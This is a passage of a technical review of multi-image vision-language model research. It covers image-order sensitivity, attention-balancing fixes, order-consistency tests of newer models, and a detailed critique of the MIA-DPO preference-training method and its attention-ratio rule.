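| Mantis | 48.34–51.52 | 49.22–52.34 | 28.35 | 16.23 |
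| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 49.34–55.43 | 53.20–56.08 | 31.89 | 11.20 |

Averaged over these models and all four benchmarks, inconsistency fell from 30.8% to 10.3%. The lowest scores rose more than the highest, so SoFA mainly helps with image orders that a model handles badly. It helped most on tasks where recency bias should do the most harm. Accuracy rose by 6.84 points on visual retrieval, where the model has to match the first image to one of the later ones. In a test that hides the relevant content among many images, the gain was 1.74 points with three images and 5.92 points with a hundred.

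SoFA usually raised accuracy by two or three points on complete benchmarks with the images in their original order, though VILA lost half a point on Mantis-Eval. Park and colleagues had less success with their own version of SoFA. Xian and colleagues suspect that any attention mask the model didn't train with will limit such a method. Preference training with two-way attention could reduce this mismatch between training and use, and training on reordered images avoids it by leaving the mask unchanged.

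The best value of σ depends on the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for NLVR2, which consists of image pairs, MVBench, which consists of video frames, and MIRB, which mixes several kinds of task:

| σ | NLVR2 | MVBench | MIRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal) | 84.77 | 34.87 | 50.27 |
| 0.25 | 85.41 | 37.28 | 52.34 |
| 0.50 | 86.30 | 36.56 | 51.86 |
| 0.75 | 86.83 | 35.07 | 51.14 |
| 1 (two-way) | 85.37 | 34.20 | 50.53 |

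Tian and colleagues explain that video depends on frame order, which a high σ obscures, while the order of a pair of images rarely matters. This is plausible, but MIRB scores are also highest at σ = 0.25, and several of its tasks were order-neutral enough to be used in the shuffling test. The researchers choose σ for each task using 32 validation examples. One answer out of 32 is worth 3.1 points, at least as much as the difference between the best and worst values in any column, so the choice could easily be due to chance.

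### Balancing attention between images

Li and colleagues start from attention instead of the mask. In one of their examples, a model overlooked a surfboard in Image 1, and across its layers it paid less attention to Image 1 than to Image 2. Their correction, Dynamic Attention Balancing, evens out the attention between images while the model runs. For each text token and each attention head, it adds up the attention to each image. If the images together receive more than 0.2 of the total, it moves each image's share part of the way towards the average:

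$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + \alpha\,\frac{\bar{r} - r_k}{N_k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention to token *i* of image *k*, $r_k$ is the attention to that whole image, $\bar{r}$ is the average of $r_k$ over the images, $N_k$ is the number of tokens in the image, and α is 0.5. If three images receive 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the average is 0.20 and the corrected shares are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, so the total remains 0.60. Every token in an image gains or loses the same amount, so the tokens that stood out within an image still do. A token with very little attention could end up below zero, which the software has to prevent.

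The gains were small, averaging 0.8 points and reaching at most two across four models and MIHBench's three tasks. These figures leave out an apparent misprint. Li and colleagues report that the correction raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on the identity task from 51.88% to 55.25%, but their precision and recall figures imply that it rose to 52.25%. They also tested two of the models on three general benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.7 points. These tests measure accuracy in one image order, so they don't show whether the answers became more consistent when the order changed.

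Equal attention suits MIHBench because its questions concern all the images at once. For a question about the car in Image 2, the model should attend mostly to Image 2, and balancing would shift some of its attention to the other images.

Changing the model's attention may also be the wrong fix. When Xian and colleagues averaged five examples in which the fourth image was correct, the model's attention peaked at Image 4, but its most probable answer was "3". Their method therefore corrects the output. They rotate a few calibration examples so that the right image appears in every position, and record which numbers the model tends to choose for each position. For a new question, they use attention to estimate where the right image is and remove the preference they recorded for that position. They report accuracy gains of more than 40% over existing methods, in a task where the answer is always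 the number of an image.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models that Tian and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 newer ones in May 2026. They asked each question in six orders and counted it as changed if any of the six answers differed. For image order, they removed questions that refer to positions, which left 195 from MedFrameQA and 18 from Mantis-Eval. The table gives the share of changed questions in per cent for some of the models, along with a separate test of option order:

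| Model | Image order | Option order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 14 | 17 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 26 | 27 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 31 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 35 | 79 |
| Average of all 18 | 24 | 36 |

Every model changed some of its answers when the image order changed. The strongest models changed 10% to 15% of their answers across six orders, while GPT-4o changed 25% between two. The strongest models therefore seem steadier than GPT-4o, since six orders give at least as many chances for an answer to change as two. The comparison is rough because the strongest models answered different questions, most of them medical.

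Some of these changes would happen even if the order stayed the same. Paruchuri and colleagues also sent the two Gemini models the same MedFrameQA questions six times, unchanged, at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model repeat its answers. Gemini-Pro 3.1 still changed its answer on 3% of the questions, compared with 10% when the order varied. For Gemini-Flash 3 the figures were 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order could be noise. They did not run this control on the other models for these questions, but those models' rates probably include some noise too.

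A low rate doesn't mean a model is accurate either. A model that always answers "B" never changes its answer when the images move, but it picks different content whenever the options move. The smallest Qwen model may have a similar bias, since its rate was 35% for image order and 79% for option order, although the two tests used different questions. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting the questions a model gets right in every order. On their yes/no questions, InternVL3.5-4B averaged 76.6% accuracy over the two orders but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly in both.

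It is less clear which positions the newest models favour. Paruchuri and colleagues counted changes in answers but didn't measure accuracy at each position, so their results can't confirm either recency bias or the U-shaped curve. LLaVA-OneVision's preference for the seventh of eight images fits neither pattern well, because under both the model would favour the eighth image over the seventh. A developer who wants to correct a model's bias therefore has to measure it on that model.

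## Choosing rejected answers by where the model's attention went

Developers can also use attention weights to select training data. MIA-DPO (Multi-Image Augmented Direct Preference Optimization) has a model answer questions about several images, and uses an answer as a rejected answer if too little of the model's attention went to the target image. Liu and colleagues released the method in October 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. At the time, multi-image training questions were scarce, and paying people or a commercial model to judge the answers was expensive. MIA-DPO needs only a single-image dataset and the model being trained. It raised the average score on five multi-image benchmarks by 3.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 4.3 for InternLM-XC2.5, a newer model that had already trained on multi-image data.

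### Step 1: adding unrelated images

The questions come from LLaVA-665k, a set of about 665,000 training examples, nearly all of which consist of an image, a question and an answer. Liu and colleagues take a random sample, add unrelated images to each example, and reword the question to name the target image. For example, "What animals are in the image?" becomes "What animals are in Image1?" The correct answer is still "two giraffes", because the target image hasn't changed. In their illustration, the model instead answered that there were two dogs and two sheep.

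They combine the images in three formats:

| Format | Number of pictures | What the model receives | How the question names the target | Error it is mainly meant to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 2 to 5 | Separate images with numbers in the text | "In Image2" | Sequence confusion |
| Grid collage | 2 to 9 | One image made of numbered pictures, in one to three rows or columns | "In Image2" | Element interference |
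| Picture-in-picture | 2 | One image with a smaller picture pasted into the centre of a larger one | "the middle image" | Element interference |

Each extra image in a sequence lengthens the input with another block of tokens that the model could mistake for the target image's. In one published pair, the task is to caption the second of five images. The chosen answer describes a train with a banner, and the rejected answer describes a plane with a number on its tail.

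A collage puts many objects close together in one image. The image encoder processes all the pictures at once, so the vectors for one picture can pick up content from its neighbours before they reach the language model. That can't happen in a sequence, where the encoder handles each image separately. LLaVA-1.5 also reads a collage row by row, crossing the left picture and then the right one, so the tokens of neighbouring pictures alternate. Picture-in-picture works in a similar way. In one example, the model had to identify the type of workspace in the central picture. The dataset's answer is a cluttered office, but the model described a kitchen workspace with a donut on it, probably taking those details from the background.

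Collages also shrink the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 turns any image into 576 tokens, so each picture in a grid of nine gets about 64 instead of the 576 it would get as a separate image. A wrong answer about a small picture may be due only to lost detail. To rule this out, a tester can run the target-alone test with the picture shrunk to the same size.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 separately on 20,000 pairs of each format. Average scores on the five multi-image benchmarks were 42.6% for sequences, 42.4% for collages and 42.7% for picture-in-picture, compared with 43.4% for all three together. They conclude that the formats address different errors. The evidence is thin, because the combined set was also larger, at 28,900 pairs, and the benchmarks don't count the two errors separately. Counting both errors before and after training on each format would test whether each one mainly prevents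 a single error.

### Step 2: measuring the attention ratio

The model now answers each multi-image question, and the developer may sample several answers to the same question. The attention ratio of an answer *y* is

$$R(y) = \frac{A_{\text{target}}}{A_{\text{all}}}$$

where $A_{\text{target}}$ is the attention to the target image and $A_{\text{all}}$ is the attention to all the images. Liu and colleagues don't spell out how they add up the weights. A natural way is to take every token of the answer, add up its attention weights on the tokens of an image, and then sum over the answer. The ratio can differ between two answers to the same question because each answer's tokens have their own attention weights.

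The denominator must include only attention to the images. Liu and colleagues' definition refers to "the total amount of attention values", which could also include attention to text, but their description of the thresholds makes clear that they mean attention across the input images. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that, after the first few layers, most of the attention from a generated word goes to the text of the question. If the denominator included that text, even an answer that drew only on the right image would usually have a ratio below 0.5.

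What counts as the target depends on the format:

- **Sequence:** all the tokens of the image that the question names, compared with the tokens of all the images.
- **Grid collage:** the tokens that cover the named picture, compared with those of the whole collage.
- **Picture-in-picture:** the tokens that cover the central area, compared with those of the whole image.

For the last two formats, the developer has to work out which patches each picture covers. Suppose both pictures are square and the smaller one is half as wide as the larger. In LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 by 24 patches, the smaller picture covers the middle 12 by 12, or 144 of the 576 tokens. If the border between two pictures doesn't line up with the grid, some patches will contain parts of both, so the developer also needs a rule for those.

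Fast attention software usually doesn't store the attention weights this method needs, because they take up a lot of memory. One solution is to generate the answers with the fast software, then run each question and its answer through the model again with ordinary attention and keep only the weights from the answer's tokens.

### Why the middle layers

Liu and colleagues plotted attention layer by layer for a question about five images. They saw no distinct pattern across the images in early layers such as 4 to 6 or late layers such as 28 to 30. In middle layers such as 15 to 17, some images received much more attention than others, so they measure the ratio there. They don't list the exact layers they used, and they show the plot for only one question.

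Studies of single images partly support this choice. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found consistently high attention to image tokens in layers 5 to 26. The words for objects seem to accumulate visual information in layers 5 to 18, and from layer 19 the image tokens correspond to words that fit the picture. *What's in the Image?* instead found high attention to the image in layers 0 to 5, then a sharp drop, and a moderate rise in layers 20 to 40. *MINT* (2025) reports almost no attention to the image after the second layer.

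These findings are only a limited challenge to MIA-DPO because they concern the total attention given to the images, whereas the attention ratio depends on how that attention is divided among them. Even a small total can be divided very unevenly. High attention also doesn't prove that a layer matters for the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly by blocking the flow of image information through individual attention heads. The heads that mattered most for passing that information to the text were in the middle to late layers. This supports using middle layers better than a plot of attention weights does, but it also suggests that developers should try somewhat later layers.

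When the total attention to the images varies between layers, the averaging method can affect whether an answer is rejected. Suppose one layer gives 0.40 of its attention to the images, including 0.10 to the target, and another gives 0.10 to the images, including 0.08 to the target. Adding up the attention across layers before dividing gives a ratio of 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. Calculating each layer's ratio first and then averaging gives (0.25 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.53. With four images, where the threshold is 0.5, the answer is rejected under the first method but not the second. The first method seems safer because it gives more weight to layers that attend more to the images, and a ratio based on very little attention may not mean much.

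### Step 3: applying the threshold

An answer becomes a rejected answer if its ratio is at or below a threshold, which depends on the number of pictures. The last column of the table shows the target's share if every picture received equal attention:

| Pictures | Threshold for sequences | Threshold for collages | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
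| 5 | 0.5 | – | 0.20 |
| 6 | – | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 9 | – | 0.4 | 0.11 |

For picture-in-picture, the threshold is 0.6.

Suppose three images receive 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 of the attention to images, and the question is about the second. The ratio is 0.50, which is below 0.6, so the answer is rejected even though the target received more attention than either of the other images. For every sequence, and for collages of up to four pictures, an answer avoids rejection only if the target receives more attention than all the other pictures combined.

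The rule also becomes stricter relative to an equal share as the number of pictures grows. The threshold is 1.4 times the equal share with two pictures and 3.6 times with nine, so with nine pictures an answer with 0.38 of the attention on the target is still rejected.

Liu and colleagues set these values after plotting the ratios for each number of pictures. The average ratio fell as they added pictures, but the distribution kept its general shape, so they lowered the threshold too. They don't report choosing the values by checking which answers were wrong. A developer who applies the method to another model should plot its ratios first, because the same threshold could reject nearly all of one model's answers and very few of another's.

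The rule doesn't use the answer's content, so it can reject a correct answer if the model's attention was spread across the images. Answers above the threshold don't enter the training data, even if they are wrong.

### The chosen answer

The chosen answer is the one LLaVA-665k already contains for the target image. This avoids the need to write or judge a better answer, but the two answers in a pair then come from different sources and can differ in style as well as content.

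In five of the seven example collage pairs that Liu and colleagues published, the rejected answer begins with "In Image1" or "In Image2". None of the chosen answers do, because they were written for a single image. DPO rewards any difference that separates chosen from rejected answers, so the model could reduce its loss by learning not to begin answers with an image number, which would not help it find the right image. Developers could avoid this by removing the phrase from the rejected answers or adding it to the chosen ones.

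### Step 4: filtering the pairs

Three filters then remove unsuitable pairs. Liu and colleagues say what each filter is meant to prevent but give no cut-off values, so anyone repeating the procedure has to choose them or look for them in the published code.

The first filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

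$y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had picked each token from four equally likely ones. Liu and colleagues remove pairs with high perplexity, which they say makes invented content more likely. This is an odd reason to discard a rejected answer, which is supposed to contain an error. A better reason may be that high-perplexity text is often garbled or unusual. The model would rarely produce such text anyway, so it gains little from learning to avoid it.

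The second filter compares the lengths of the two answers. The log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over an answer's tokens, so long answers can dominate the loss. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a rejected answer of 40 tokens reaches a log-ratio of −4, while one of five tokens reaches only −0.5. When the rejected answers are much longer than the chosen ones, the model can reduce its loss by learning to write short answers. In one published picture-in-picture pair, the chosen answer is one sentence about a woman playing a video game, while the rejected answer says that nobody is playing a game and adds a sentence about a man on the phone, a table and a potted plant.

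The third filter removes pairs whose answers are too similar, measured by edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Changing "The car is white" to "The car is red" takes five edits. Liu and colleagues argue that very similar answers make learning harder. The DPO loss gets no signal from an opening that both answers share, because the model gives those words the same probability in both answers and they cancel out. Only "white" and "red" remain in this example. A rejected answer that closely resembles the dataset's answer may also be correct, and training on it would then make a correct answer less probable.

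But a strict cut-off would discard the pair about the car, which is the kind of pair that is useful for teaching attribution because its answers differ only in the disputed colour. Differences in style can also distort the edit distance. In one collage pair, the chosen answer calls an airplane "blue and white", while the rejected answer calls it "white" and begins with "In Image1". That opening phrase, including its comma and space, adds 11 characters to the distance, whereas the colour difference adds only 9. It would make sense to remove such phrases before applying the filter.

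Liu and colleagues report that the filters raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on the five benchmarks from 42.3% to 43.4%. Most of the gain came from BLINK, where accuracy rose from 38.7% to 42.9%. That rise may be partly chance, because the BLINK score also varied a lot with the length of training. It was 41.3% after one pass through the data, 38.5% after two and 42.9% after three. The filters take little compute, so there is little reason to leave them out, but their benefit is uncertain.

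### Step 5: training

The remaining pairs go into training with the DPO loss and the NLL term. The table gives the number of pairs for each model:

| Model | Sequence | Grid collage | Picture-in-picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15,100 | 9,300 | 4,500 | 28,900 |
| InternLM-XC2.5 | 11,700 | 7,800 | 3,600 | 23,100 |

About half of the pairs in both datasets are sequences. Each model has its own dataset because the rejected answers are ones it produced, selected by its own attention. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller number of pairs for InternLM-XC2.5 to its earlier training on multiple images, which they believe taught it to attend to the right image more often. This is plausible, but the totals support it only if both models started with the same number of questions, which the paper doesn't give.

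The settings are:

- **Model size:** 7 billion parameters for both models.
- **Passes through the data:** 3.
- **Learning rate:** 0.00005.
- **β:** 0.1.
- **Weight of the NLL term:** 0.1.

A developer with limited computing power could start with a single pass. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 43.3% on the five benchmarks after one pass, 42.5% after two and 43.4% after three, so the two extra passes tripled the training for a gain of 0.1 points.

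## Whether low attention to the right image identifies a wrong answer

MIA-DPO rejects answers based on where the model's attention went, without checking whether the answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues support this rule with a few illustrated examples and the trained models' benchmark scores. They don't report what share of the rejected answers were wrong, so the evidence for the rule is mostly indirect.

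### Results on the five multi-image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, released in October 2023, and InternLM-XC2.5, released in July 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both models and for the three single-image methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5. The MMMU benchmark consists of college-level questions, some with only one image.

| Model and training | MMMU | BLINK | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | MVBench | Average |
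|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| with LLaVA-RLHF | 34.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| with HA-DPO | 35.8 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| with POVID | 35.2 | 19.9 | 37.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |
| with MIA-DPO | 36.3 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| InternLM-XC2.5 | 41.4 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 70.7 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| with MIA-DPO | 42.6 | 47.7 | 60.4 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 57.9 |

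Both models improved on all five benchmarks, but half of InternLM-XC2.5's average gain comes from Mantis-Eval, the smallest. Mantis-Eval has 217 questions, so InternLM-XC2.5's gain of 11.1 points means 24 more correct answers. Its average gain across the other four benchmarks is about 2.7 points. LLaVA-1.5 gained five correct answers on Mantis-Eval.

The training had little effect on scores for single-image questions. LLaVA-1.5's average on seven single-image benchmarks went from 51.6% to 51.7%, while InternLM-XC2.5's fell from 74.2% to 73.5%. InternLM-XC2.5 lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on four of the seven and gained 1.4 on one. Liu and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between single-image and multi-image tasks. InternLM-XC2.5's average drop is smaller than the 4% average drop they cite for Jiang and colleagues' supervised multi-image training.

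### How much the single-image methods achieved

Some of the gains don't seem to require multi-image pairs. HA-DPO uses only single images, yet it raised LLaVA-1.5's MVBench score by 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for MIA-DPO. LLaVA-RLHF, also a single-image method, raised the BLINK score by 3.7 points, compared with 5.8 for MIA-DPO. MIA-DPO has a clearer advantage on Mantis-Eval and NLVR2, where all three single-image methods scored below LLaVA-1.5 without preference training. But even with MIA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 54.2% on NLVR2, where guessing scores about 50%.

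POVID's score on NLVR2 is so far below chance that it suggests unusable answers rather than poor image understanding. Its 19.9% on BLINK fits this explanation, because guessing would score 25% even if every question had four options. If the software counted unusable answers as wrong and POVID guessed on the rest, POVID gave usable answers to only about 43% of the NLVR2 questions.

The test procedure makes this explanation more likely. For BLINK, NLVR2 and Mantis-Eval, Liu and colleagues added a short instruction to each question, such as "Return the choice directly", so they could extract the chosen option. POVID's training may have made the model less likely to follow this instruction. However, POVID lost only four points on Mantis-Eval, so the instruction can't be the only cause of its losses.

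Excluding BLINK and NLVR2 cuts MIA-DPO's lead over POVID from 12.7 points to 2.5. MIA-DPO then averages 40.0%, and POVID averages 37.5%, almost the same as the untrained model's 37.7%.

### What the ablations show

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Liu and colleagues ran several on LLaVA-1.5. The last column of the table, calculated from their scores, leaves out BLINK:

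| Version | MMMU | BLINK | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | MVBench | Average | Without BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Full method | 36.3 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Selection by GPT-4o-mini | 36.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| No filters after selection | 35.3 | 38.7 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 39.4 | 42.3 | 43.2 |
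| Sequences only | 37.3 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 43.3 |
| Collages only | 37.1 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Picture-in-picture only | 37.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 39.8 | 42.7 | 43.2 |

Every trained version beat the untrained model, so training on these pairs seems to help. The differences between the trained versions are much smaller. Without BLINK, they all score within about 0.6 points of each other. Liu and colleagues report one score per version and no repeated runs, so it's unclear whether any of these differences would appear again if the training were repeated.

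The experiment with GPT-4o-mini comes closest to testing the attention rule. Liu and colleagues replaced the attention measurement with a score from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the model's answer with the question and the dataset's answer and rated it from 0 to 10. Answers that scored below 7 became the rejected answers. The resulting model averaged 42.7%, compared with 43.4% for selection by attention.

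Liu and colleagues conclude that using attention to identify wrong answers is cheaper and better than using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It is cheaper, but a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence that it is better, since training for two passes instead of three made a larger difference. The scoring instructions also put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage because they allow an answer with some errors to score from 6 to 8. A mostly correct description with one colour taken from another image could score 7 and avoid being rejected. A stricter judge, asked only whether any detail was wrong, would have been a better comparison.

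The filters removed only about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 1,500. It seems unlikely that so few pairs could lower the average by 1.1 points, which is another reason to think part of the difference is chance.

The single formats can be compared fairly only with each other, not with the larger mixture. Liu and colleagues entered the benchmark images as separate images, which should favour a model trained on sequences. But after training on sequences alone, the NLVR2 score was slightly lower than before training. Picture-in-picture, where the model receives a single image, scored higher on NLVR2 and had the highest average of the three formats. If the gains came mainly from learning to tell separate images apart, the opposite result would be more likely.

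### Two missing controls

A control for the attention rule would use the same questions and the same number of pairs, but pick the rejected answers at random from all the answers the model produced. If a model trained on these pairs also scored about 43.4%, the attention rule would have contributed nothing. The October 2024 version of the paper doesn't include this control. The run without filters can't replace it, because its rejected answers still had to pass the attention rule.

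A second control would be to train the model with the NLL term alone and no rejected answers. The model would learn to reproduce correct answers to questions such as "What animals are in Image1?" These question-answer pairs resemble the examples that Jiang and colleagues use to teach a model what image numbers mean, so training on them could by itself improve multi-image scores.

The NLL term may also be stronger than its weight of 0.1 suggests. At the start of training, a small increase in the log-probability of the chosen answer reduces the DPO loss by β × 0.5, or 0.05, per unit. Liu and colleagues write the NLL term without dividing it by the length of the answer, so the same increase reduces that term by 0.1 per unit:

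$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial\,(0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}})}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| = 0.1$$

By this calculation, two thirds of the initial push towards the chosen answer comes from the NLL term, which does not depend on the rejected answer. If the training code divides this term by the answer's length, as Pang and colleagues do, its share would fall to one sixth for a chosen answer of ten tokens.

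Some evidence suggests that the NLL term is not the main cause of the gains. When Liu and colleagues raised its weight to 0.2 or 0.3, the average fell from 43.3% to 42.0% after one pass through the data. If the gains came from imitating the chosen answers, a larger weight would probably not have hurt. But too much weight can also cause overfitting, so this result doesn't replace the control. The abstract of the paper's 2025 conference version gives the same average gains, 3.0 and 4.3 points.

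Liu and colleagues also plotted attention before and after training for three questions. In all three, the image named in the question received more attention after training. The method aims for this change, but three examples can't establish that it happens generally. Liu and colleagues could easily have reported the average attention ratio before and after training.

### Attention and correctness can come apart

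Well before MIA-DPO, researchers disagreed about what attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace (2019) published *Attention is not Explanation*, a paper on text models, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) treat the question as still open in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. An attention weight measures how much of a token's information enters the mixture in one layer. It doesn't measure how much that information affects the answer, which also depends on what the token contains and what later layers do with it.

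Information can also reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens. The question's tokens can attend to every image, so they may pick up the colour of the car in an early layer and pass it on to the answer. The answer would then be right even if its own tokens attended little to the car. When the images are in a sequence, the tokens of Image 3 can also absorb content from Image 1, so attention to Image 3 doesn't always mean that the model is using what Image 3 shows. MIA-DPO's ratio doesn't capture either route, so it can reject a correct answer.

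Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether focused attention predicts correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to each patch of a single image. They then measured its entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly over the image, and counted the separate areas that received the most attention. On 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas, where 0 means no relationship.

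They then trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention, using the correct labels. It predicted whether an answer was right with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to guessing. A more complex classifier that used attention from all 32 layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, but simple measures of how focused it is don't capture that information.

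Answers with more focused attention were not noticeably more likely to be right, but attention still mattered for producing them. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma.

This is only indirect evidence against MIA-DPO, because it concerns the shape of attention within one image. A model that focuses sharply on the wrong car would count as focused in these tests, whereas MIA-DPO's ratio would be low if that car were in another image. The two papers by Mann and colleagues share most of their figures, so they count as one result.

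*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence in their deep layers and still answer wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details in pictures of three-legged animals and altered car logos but gave answers that fit its prior knowledge.

MIA-DPO would leave out most errors of this kind, since their attention ratio would be high. This shrinks the training set but does little harm. A model that gives a three-legged dog four legs hasn't confused two images, and such a pair wouldn't teach it to tell images apart. The example from Xian and colleagues is more of a problem, because the model named the wrong image even though its attention peaked at the right one. Errors like that belong in the training data, but the attention rule would probably leave them out.

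### Image tokens that attract attention without carrying content

Some image tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the model is writing about. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls these visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5, the same few patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and most of them were in the background. Text tokens such as the marker at the start of the input behave the same way.

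Kang and colleagues identify sinks by their vectors. A sink has extremely large values in a few fixed places, which depend on the language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are numbers 1415 and 2533 in the list. They compare the largest of these values with the typical size of all the values in the vector:

$$\phi(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\max_{d \in S} |x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d^2}}$$

Here **x** is the token's vector, *D* is the number of entries in it, and *S* is the set of special positions. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20.

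To test whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked attention from text tokens to the sinks. The model's performance barely changed, but it fell substantially when they instead blocked attention to the same number of random image tokens. Despite their high attention weights, the sinks also added less to the text tokens' vectors than random image tokens did.

Sinks could distort MIA-DPO's ratio because it counts all attention to an image equally. Suppose a model sees two images and gives 0.12 of its attention to the target's informative tokens and 0.04 to the distractor's. The ratio is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.7, so the answer isn't rejected. If each image also contains sinks that receive 0.10, the ratio falls to 0.22/0.36, or about 0.61, and the answer is rejected although the model used the same information. The ratio would be 0.89 if all the sinks were in the target and 0.33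 if they were all in the distractor.

Kang and colleagues studied single images, so it isn't clear how sinks are distributed over several. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) traces sinks to the language model's processing and finds that they don't correspond to the tokens with unusually large values in the image encoder. The tokens that become sinks are nearly identical across images before they enter the language model, with a similarity above 0.95. If every image supplies a few such tokens, each image in a sequence could have its own sinks, which would move the ratio towards an equal share. This is an inference, and the language model might still favour the sinks of one image over those of another.

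The same study finds that image tokens begin to act as sinks only after the second layer. MIA-DPO's middle layers are therefore exposed to the problem. A developer can remove the sinks from both parts of the ratio:

$$R'(y) = \frac{\text{attention to the target's tokens with } \phi < 20}{\text{attention to all images' tokens with } \phi < 20}$$

The choice of attention heads may matter too. Kang and colleagues found that heads that put a large share of their image attention on non-sink tokens tend to focus on the relevant part of the image, while other heads scatter their attention. When they shifted attention from sinks to the rest of the image in the focused heads only, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. An attention ratio based on the focused heads might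 therefore be more informative than an average over all heads. Liu and colleagues tested neither change.

### The position of the target image

MIA-DPO's thresholds depend on the number of images but not on the position of the target. Many open models of that period used later images better than earlier ones. If their attention was also higher on later images, using the same threshold for every position would reject more answers about early images. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't report the attention ratio for each position.

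Suppose a model answers correctly about each of three images, with an attention ratio of 0.50 when the target comes first and 0.65 when it comes last. With the threshold at 0.6, MIA-DPO rejects the answer about the first image but not the one about the last. The training data would then contain too many rejected answers about early images, including correct ones. Some imbalance could be useful if the model makes more mistakes about early images, but the rule doesn't distinguish mistakes from a general tendency to attend less to those images.

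One solution is to set a separate threshold for each position, for example by rejecting the 30% of answers with the lowest ratios at that position. Another is to place every target in each position and compare each ratio with the average for its position.

### How accurate the signal needs to be

Low attention to the right image can help select training data even if it doesn't explain the model's answers, as long as it occurs more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Selection mistakes also do limited harm in MIA-DPO, because the chosen answer always comes from the dataset. If the dataset is right and the rejected answer is also correct, the pair contains two correct answers. Training on it makes one correct wording less probable and teaches the model differences in style, but doesn't teach it to prefer a wrong answer.

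The most relevant support comes from *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, which reports a correlation of 0.34 between correct answers and attention to the correct option. Models attended much more to the correct option than to the others when they were right, but about equally to the correct option and the one they chose when they were wrong. This measure is closer to MIA-DPO's ratio than those of Mann and colleagues are, because it concerns how attention is divided between alternatives.

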